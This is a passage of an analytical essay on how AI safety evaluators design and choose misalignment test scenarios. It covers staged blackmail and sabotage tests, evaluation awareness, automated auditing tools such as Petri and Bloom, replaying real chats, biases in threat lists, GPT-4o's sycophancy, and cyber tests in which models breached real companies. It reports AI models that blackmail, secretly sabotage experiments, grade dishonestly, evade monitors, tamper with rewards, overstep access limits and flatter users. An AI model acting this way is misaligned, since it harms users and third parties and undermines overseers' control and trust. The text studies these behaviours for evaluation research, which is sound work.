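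A claim about a model's tendencies needs much more evidence. Evaluators have to compare the scene with a control, repeat it many times, vary its details and check that the model isn't simply obeying an instruction. Even then, they have measured only how often the model misbehaves in that kind of scene. To predict how often the model will misbehave in the world, they also need to know how often such scenes arise.

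Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run a billion agent sessions a year and that one in 100 million closely resembles the blackmail scene. A model with a 96% blackmail rate would make about ten attempts a year. If one session in a million resembled the scene, the model would make 960. The test does not show which figure is closer to the truth. Salib argues that similar situations arise frequently because companies often replace their models. Replacement is common, but it rarely coincides with proof of an affair, unsupervised access to email and the failure of every honest alternative.

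Anthropic said in June 2025 that it knew of no real case of this kind of misconduct. By 2026, at least one similar incident had occurred. A volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into reversing the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls the incident a real-world warning sign. One case can't show how often this happens, but it makes coercion by an AI agent harder to dismiss as an artefact of staged tests.

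Their own study, a follow-up to Anthropic's, uses scenarios that leave the model more room to behave well. In one, the model works on an AI research project and objects to an experiment, but its manager overrules it. The model could refuse to continue, but in 11 of 20 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment while presenting it as legitimate. Eleven other models did something similar in only one of 220 total runs, although many of them interfered openly.

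Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched deliberately for failures and developed this scene mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have led another model to sabotage the experiment more often. Twenty runs are also very few, so a model that never sabotaged the experiment could still have a true sabotage rate of about 14%. It would help if researchers always reported how hard they searched. Palisade, for example, says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, which suggests the behaviour was not hard to provoke.

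Another experiment in the same study has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues want. The researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. They then changed one sentence about how the answers would be used in training:

- When a correct answer would discourage future models from refusing, Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly in 85.6% of cases.
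- When the consequence was reversed, it did so in 16.7%.
- When they mentioned no consequence, it did so in 27.8%.

The transcripts stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors in the first condition. When the models had the honest option of declining, Mythos Preview's error rate in that condition fell to 4.4%, but Sonnet 4.6 still answered incorrectly in 26.7% of cases. Removing alternatives therefore makes misconduct much more common, but it doesn't account for all of it.

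This experiment supports a causal claim about how some Claude models grade transcripts, but it doesn't show that these models are less reliable graders than their competitors. GPT-5.5's error rate was only 11.1% in the first condition, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, topics the researchers chose because Claude models often treat them as morally important.

### When the model recognises the test

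A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Contrived scenarios probably make this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, more likely, because the features that encourage misconduct can also reveal that the scenario is a test.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which may not measure the same thing. In 2025, one group showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Their answers were often correct. Summerfield and colleagues object that recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from recognising that one is being tested, much as an image classifier can identify indoor scenes without any information about where its own computer is.

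A model's reasoning during a test can help show whether it suspects the scenario is contrived. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Google DeepMind's basic shutdown test, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of cases. With an advance warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this speculation. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. Suspicion of a test was associated with better behaviour in the blackmail study, but it may have contributed to worse behaviour in the shutdown test.

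In the 2026 measurements, models varied widely in how often they voiced suspicion that they were being tested. In the research-sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five, and no model from another developer did so in more than two. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and four of the eight where it didn't. That difference is far too small to show that suspicion made sabotage more or less likely. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model stated no suspicion, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

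Anthropic has tried to get around this in tests of Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising an evaluation. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is reassuring if the method works as intended, but Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

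The company therefore relies most on monitoring how its staff use a model in their work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But extreme situations rarely come up in ordinary work, so evaluators still have to stage them and accept some risk that the model will realise it is being tested.

A staged test can also miss a problem simply because it never creates the conditions that trigger it. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit never created those conditions and failed to detect the problem, but its monitoring of the model's actions did catch the harmful behaviour.

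## Scenarios written by models or taken from real use

A few experts can write only a limited number of scenarios by hand, and they mostly write about dangers they already have in mind. Evaluators can widen the list by having AI models write and run scenarios, by combining parts from a fixed set, or by replaying conversations from real use.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated testing, in October 2025. A test starts with a seed instruction, in which a person briefly describes a situation to explore. One built-in seed concerns flattery of a user having a manic episode.

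From that description, an "auditor" model invents the user, writes background instructions for the model under test, and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with it. The auditor makes up the output of any tools, so nobody has to build a working inbox or company network. If the tested model resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 qualities and cites the messages behind each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, a full run typically takes a few hours.

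Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models in the first release of Petri and found deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents and private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It has four stages:

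1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour.
3. It runs each scenario, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript, and another model reports on the whole set.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean that the model and the researchers ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next, at 0.75. The sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for Petri 2.0, for which three models from different companies scored every transcript.

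Gupta and colleagues also gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of ten such quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. These results are good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour described in advance, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

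To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic rewrote the existing seeds for Petri 2.0 and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' stated suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much unstated suspicion fell.

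As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. A better score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Anthropic has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. In the current version, the filter for unrealistic auditor messages is off by default, so two groups that report Petri scores may have run tests that differ considerably in realism.

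### What the human seeds still decide

Petri can reveal behaviour that a seed's writer did not expect. The judge scores every quality in every transcript, so a seed about flattery can also expose a lie. But the auditor mostly adds detail to situations that people have chosen.

Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm a wide range of situations, including some that are not immediately plausible, and then drop any that are redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. It also suggests trying some drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is an efficient way to check whether a seed works, but it favours misconduct that older models already showed. A seed about something only a much more capable model would attempt might produce no misconduct in an older model and be discarded.

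The mix of seeds also affects the scores. A model's average deception score depends on how many seeds give it a reason to deceive, a proportion that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Evaluators can use the average to compare two models on the same seeds, but not to estimate how often a model deceives in ordinary use.

Bloom's results similarly depend on its examples. For a benchmark on self-preservation, Gupta and colleagues supplied a blackmail transcript from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study as an example, so the new scenarios were derived from one of the best-known existing ones. In a separate test of whether models favour their own work, Opus 4.1 wrote a different but equally valid kind of scenario when it had no examples. The examples made the bias easier to elicit but steered the model towards a format people had already used.

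Results also depend on which model writes and runs the scenarios. When the researchers asked for scenarios about political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats. They also had different models run the same scenarios on a model that had been given a habit of growing increasingly cheerful. When GPT-5 ran them, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point out of ten, compared with about six points when the other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely present.

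### Scenarios built from parts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took a more systematic approach. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, an ability and weak control, and divided each of these into parts that they could test in AI models:

| Factor | Parts |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy |
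| Harmful capability | Autonomy, cyber skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Evasion of monitoring | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

They measured the 13 parts with 29 tasks and gave each model a score between 0 and 1 for each factor. They then multiplied the three:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

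Multiplying scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 gives a model a total of 0.096. If its evasion score were 0.1, the total would fall to 0.024. Multiplying builds in the assumption that a model needs all three factors to be dangerous. The actual totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

To test whether the score predicted behaviour, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one part from every factor. In one, a model short of memory can shut down a competing program and justify this to a monitor as routine. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, which makes 400 cases in all. A case counted as a failure only if the model did the harmful thing and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

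Across 13 models, the overall score correlated strongly with the average failure rate (0.84), but the sample is small and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all 13 were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared each model's score on each scenario with its failure rate on that scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The framework is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios they will fail.

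Some of this weakness is structural. Two scenarios combine power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage. In one, the model prepares to retrain a copy of an AI model on harmful data, and in the other it encrypts a company's archive and demands more privileges. A model's score is the same for both, so the score can't predict any difference in the model's behavior between them.

The prompts also elicit some of the behaviour that the framework attributes to motive. One scenario is meant to show curiosity overriding an order to destroy malware, but in the published example the system instructions tell the model to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder first. A model that complies may be obedient rather than curious. Some of the 29 tasks also call for harmful or evasive behaviour, so part of the correlation may reflect a general willingness to follow bad instructions. That willingness is also dangerous,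 but it is a different problem from a model forming its own goals.

### Whether the combinations cover real situations

Five motives, three capabilities and five forms of evasion allow 75 combinations. The 20 scenarios use only 17 of them, three of them twice. Self-preservation is the motive in seven scenarios, while sycophancy and bias towards AI are the motive in two each. Yet Huang and colleagues found that those two were the most pronounced motives in the models they tested. The researchers drew the scenarios from behaviour in earlier studies, which focused heavily on self-preservation.

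No scenario uses situational awareness, perhaps because recognising a monitor is not itself a way of evading one. Situational awareness still counts towards the overall evasion score, and its average was high, at 0.71.

Listing every combination would at least make such gaps visible. For example, none of the scenarios pairs sycophancy with cyber skills, although an assistant that breaks into an employee's private email to please a manager is easy to imagine. An evaluator who worked through all 75 combinations would have to consider that case and give a reason for leaving it out.

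Even a complete grid would leave out scenarios that don't fit its categories. The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer did so in public, so under this study's rule a monitor would have caught it and the case would not count as a failure. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no monitor to evade. The framework is meant to predict lasting loss of control, and neither incident was that, but both show that harm doesn't require all three factors.

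Scoring a model on each motive separately can guide retraining. When Huang and colleagues retrained one Qwen model only on the motives where it scored badly, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Retraining on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but damaged the model's general abilities more.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI builds its test scenarios from real ChatGPT conversations. It published an early version of this method in December 2025, under the name "production evaluations", and a much larger study by Williams and colleagues in June 2026. The researchers take a random sample of conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a grading model to count known kinds. After the model is released, they grade its real conversations in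 the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those from before the release.

The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and Codex, the company's coding agent. These exclusions protect privacy and simplify the work, but they remove many of the settings where a model could do the most damage.

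When the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. Most forecasts fell within two to five times the real rate.

The method did less well when compared with a simple prediction that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that prediction in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones evaluators most need to know about. The researchers had also revised their forecasts after the release, though before they looked at the results.

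The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, some of which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model, they found it without having listed it beforehand. This evidence is limited to one fairly common fault, found in a retrospective test.

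Replaying conversations largely removes the signs of a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's conversation and might notice the change of style.

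Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and running an untested model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only services. A model trying to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce.

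Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that forecasts of misalignment rates based on WildChat were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. The errors were far larger for the six categories most connected to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat is a poor source for those categories because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

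### Complaints and incidents

Real use can also supply scenarios after a model's release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether the model was to blame. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in such conversations. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the model assumed the user meant entire rows. The user ran the macro and lost everything. An evaluator could turn this into a test of whether agents check an ambiguous instruction before doing something they can't undo.

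Searching for unhappy users can miss flattery, which people often enjoy, and confident errors, which they may never discover. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults the users had not noticed, but the judges examined only conversations in which the user had become unhappy.

An incident proves that a failure can happen outside a test, which an invented scenario can't do. Anthropic recommends incidents as one of the best sources of ideas for seeds. For Bloom's benchmark on delusions, Gupta and colleagues used two real examples of models encouraging users' false beliefs about health. Near misses are useful for the same reason and are usually more common than disasters.

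An evaluator who builds a test from an incident has to decide which details matter. In the attack on the software maintainer, the important ones are probably a rejection, a named person who could reverse it, and an agent that can publish without approval. A test could keep these but replace the rejected code with a rejected grant application. Such changes reduce the chance that a newer model recognises the story from its training data, but too many would make the test a poor measure of the original danger.

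### Novelty, realism, cost and rare events

| | Written by models | Built from parts | Replayed from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Many variations on people's seeds | Unusual combinations of listed parts | Mostly what users already do |
| Realism | Invented users and tools | Working software, but often leading prompts | Real messages, with simulated tools for agents |
| Cost | Hours for a run, days for a new benchmark | A purpose-built environment for each scenario | Very large samples and access to private data |
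| Rare events | Can stage them, but not say how often they occur | Can stage them, but not say how often they occur | Measures common failures and misses most rare ones |

These methods may overlap more than they appear to in the table. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' replies to WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with published Petri results for the 11 models in both. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, even though most WildChat conversations are mundane and Petri's seeds are designed to provoke serious misconduct.

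Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure. Less reassuringly, common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall score. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. Until someone finds out, an evaluator who cares about a rare danger should look at the results for the relevant seeds rather than the average.

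Evaluators could also combine the methods by searching real conversations to estimate how often the conditions in an invented scenario arise. For the blackmail test, they would count the sessions in which an agent holds compromising information about someone who is about to replace it. They might find these rare sessions with a method like OpenAI's LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

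But the count would reflect only how people used the previous model, so evaluators still have to invent scenarios for new abilities.

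## Biases in the choice, and what the lists have missed

Psychologists have measured some of the biases that could distort a list of scenarios, but they studied students, car mechanics and professional forecasters, not people who test AI models. For other biases, such as commercial interest, the evidence comes from companies' documents and incidents. This evidence can show that a bias was possible, but rarely that it changed which scenarios were chosen.

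### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for six named causes, such as battery and ignition problems, and one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

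The researchers compared the groups, so they didn't need to know why cars really fail to start. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to three causes that were missing from another group's tree. The students with that shorter tree should therefore have assigned 46.8% to "other", but they assigned only about twice 7.8%. They had moved most of the missing failures to the causes they could see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

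Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Expertise probably helps, but it isn't a reliable way to fill the gaps in a list.

It is a reasonable inference that AI evaluators make the same mistake. Anthropic made the equivalent of an "all other problems" estimate when it claimed that its eight misalignment pathways and others like them cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". The people who made it had just studied those eight pathways in detail.

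The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this use of the list in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He argues that because Anthropic has thought specifically about how to handle each of the eight pathways, good defences against them are weak evidence of good defences against a failure it did not anticipate. He compares this to machine learning, where developers judge a model on a held-out test set of examples not used in training.

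A company could apply the same idea to its safeguards by having one team write scenarios, keep them from the people who design the safeguards, and then test the safeguards against them. It could also repeat the car experiment by giving some reviewers a list with half the pathways removed. If their estimate for "other" barely rose, the original estimate would be unreliable too.

### Vivid scenarios

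In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. A suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% in the group asked about both events and 0.14% in the group asked only about the suspension.

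Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion made the scenario more convincing because it supplied a cause. However, each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route to a suspension that the other group had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. To address both possibilities, *Burdensome Details* recommends that forecasters reduce the probability sharply for every added detail and also think of other ways the outcome could come about.

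Publicity can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers carried more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease, and people's estimates correlated closely with the coverage. This correlation doesn't show which influenced the other, since editors also print what interests their readers. People tended to underestimate deaths from undramatic causes that kill one person at a time.

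Threat models are especially open to this bias because evaluators have to make them detailed. A pathway with a named type of attacker, a weapon and five steps may become more convincing with each added step, although each one makes it less likely. An engineered plague also makes a more gripping story than a chatbot that encourages one person's delusion, as arguably does the contrived blackmail scene that made misalignment tests famous. To limit the effect, evaluators could estimate the chance of the outcome by any route before they read a pathway, then use that estimate as the upper limit for the pathway's probability.

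### Easy tests and borrowed lists

Anthropic tests AI research before other fields partly because AI research is easier to assess. This is unusually direct evidence that ease of measurement influences what a company tests, but it doesn't show how large the influence was, because Anthropic's other reasons might have led to the same choice. A company could counter the bias by reserving a fixed part of its evaluation budget for risks that have no accepted test and publishing a list of the risks it can't yet measure.

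Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI draws on Meta's criteria and acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks start from the same few categories of risk. The companies may have looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, but when they copy one another, fewer people are searching independently for failure scenarios.

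Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of overlooking a certain danger. If they search independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 2.7%. If two copy the third's list, it is 30%. Copying a rival's safeguards does not have this drawback, and Stelling and colleagues encourage companies to adopt their competitors' best practices. Each company could draft its own list of dangers before reading anyone else's, then publish the differences.

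### Commercial interest

A developer earns money from a release and loses money when a test delays it, so it has a reason to choose scenarios its models will pass. The evidence that this happens is circumstantial and doesn't show that any company dropped a scenario to protect its income. Stelling and colleagues report that companies have weakened some commitments while revising their frameworks, without a clear justification. Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way around it.

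Companies sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026 and paused work on most new features. But much of that effort protected Anthropic's own systems, and the theft of a model would hurt Anthropic directly. A company's spending on harms to its customers or to strangers is a stronger test of commercial bias.

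The obvious correction is to let people who don't profit from a release choose some of the scenarios. Government institutes already do this to a limited extent, but an auditor who only checks that a company followed its own procedures doesn't choose any scenarios.

### Narrow expertise and secrecy

Specialists can be too confident even in their own field. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

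That study measured overconfidence, not which dangers the engineers would have thought of. The idea that virologists list viruses and security researchers list break-ins is plausible but mostly an inference. Companies can reduce the risk by consulting people from other professions before they settle the list, when new suggestions are still easy to adopt.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing what the lists have missed. Some secrecy is justified, as with the classified knowledge OpenAI cited when it stopped tracking nuclear risks. Anthropic also removes some details of its training methods and the organisations it works with from its public risk reports.

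One episode in 2026 suggests how much companies can learn when a rival discloses an incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Companies could share such incidents routinely and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

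### GPT-4o's flattery: known but untested

On 25 April 2025, ten days after it revised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its staff had discussed the danger of sycophancy for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas sycophancy put the users themselves at risk.

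Some of OpenAI's in-house testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The decision fits a bias towards what can be measured, since OpenAI had figures for the model's popularity but only an impression that something was off. It also fits a bias towards results the company wants, since companies want their models to be popular. OpenAI's account doesn't show which bias mattered more. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the episode with OpenAI's safety promises and concludes that the company released the update prematurely.

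Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a suggestion from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, that the company should have a test for every goal in the Model Spec. This would have caught the missing sycophancy test, because the Model Spec already included avoiding sycophancy as a goal. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative.

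The wider gap took longer to close. In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI added two subjects to its standard tests: emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of its GPT-5 model on these and older subjects, where a higher score is better:

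| Subject | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

OpenAI had tested for self-harm for much longer, and the August version already did fairly well on that subject. It did worst on the subjects OpenAI had not routinely tested. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tests may differ in difficulty. OpenAI also chose hard cases, so the scores don't represent ordinary conversations. It trained the October version using the same guidelines that defined a good answer. Bringing in new experts lengthened the list of dangers, but the clinicians agreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

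OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. These shares are small, but for every 100 million weekly users they amount to 70,000 and 150,000 people.

Some families say ChatGPT contributed to deaths. The Associated Press report *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits* (Ortutay, 2025) describes claims that it drove people to suicide and delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering. In June 2026, a Canadian mother also sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*). These are allegations, and a lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death.

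The failure was in OpenAI's ordinary safety testing. The Preparedness Framework was not meant to cover such cases, because its threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But anyone who judges a company's list only by its catastrophic risks will overlook this kind of harm, which affects people one at a time.

Sycophancy persists, and not only in OpenAI's models. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would miss where the problem is worst.

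### Cyber tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's three incidents happened during tests of how well its models could attack computer systems. The tests ran in an outside organisation's environment, which should have had no internet connection but had one because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as evaluators usually do, so that the tests would show the models' full ability.

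In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three breached organisations had not detected the activity.

Anthropic identified two faults behind the incidents, both of which it had described in earlier system cards. One was motivated reasoning. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that it was not. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. But Anthropic had not adequately prepared for these faults to cause harm during a test. It had spent months strengthening its internal security, and it concedes that "what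 this work missed was evaluations".

The company's list of concerns therefore included the behaviour but largely omitted the setting. Anthropic's misalignment pathways include a model's escape to outside computers. In these incidents, the model had nothing to escape from, and it did not try to operate independently afterwards. Mowshowitz finds the villainy that many of the eight pathways require "cartoonish" compared with what happened at OpenAI, where most of the harm was a side effect of pursuing some other goal. This criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic's policy also covers inadvertent sabotage by a model. But break-ins at three unrelated organisations don't fit any of the eight pathways well. Mowshowitz also thinks it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber attacks out of its main threat models.

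According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison, the incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of them. The rate could be very different under other conditions, since four of the six runs affected the same organisation and most runs may have offered no opportunity for such an incident.

The design of the tests also contributed. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to take several precautions before and during a test:

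- have the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision
- confirm that the task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't
- state limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment
- monitor the model continuously and stop the run if it goes beyond its limits

Isolation alone would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

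Anthropic has since turned the summer's incidents into a scenario it can test. It trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards, then placed it in simulations based partly on those incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that this caused the original incidents. Anthropic says it probably wasn't the only cause.

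### Cheating that could spread between agents

An evaluator who tests agents one at a time can also miss how they behave in a group. An agent that rarely cheats alone might start cheating after it sees a teammate's cheating accepted, and might then keep cheating on new tasks. If so, a low rate of misconduct in single agents would not mean a low rate in teams.

The best-known lists, Anthropic's eight pathways and the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, don't treat misconduct that spreads between agents as a separate danger. The closest entries are about collusion. OpenAI, for example, worries that a model might conspire with the models that oversee it, but an agent can copy a cheat it sees without conspiring with anyone.

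Cheating on a task is far from a catastrophe, and the danger may be small. Evaluators could test this by placing one cheating agent in a team and measuring how the others respond.

### A cyber test that ran out of difficulty

Evaluators misjudged how long Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest simulated company network, would stay difficult. This was a different kind of miss, because cyber attacks are on nearly every list and evaluators test for them heavily.

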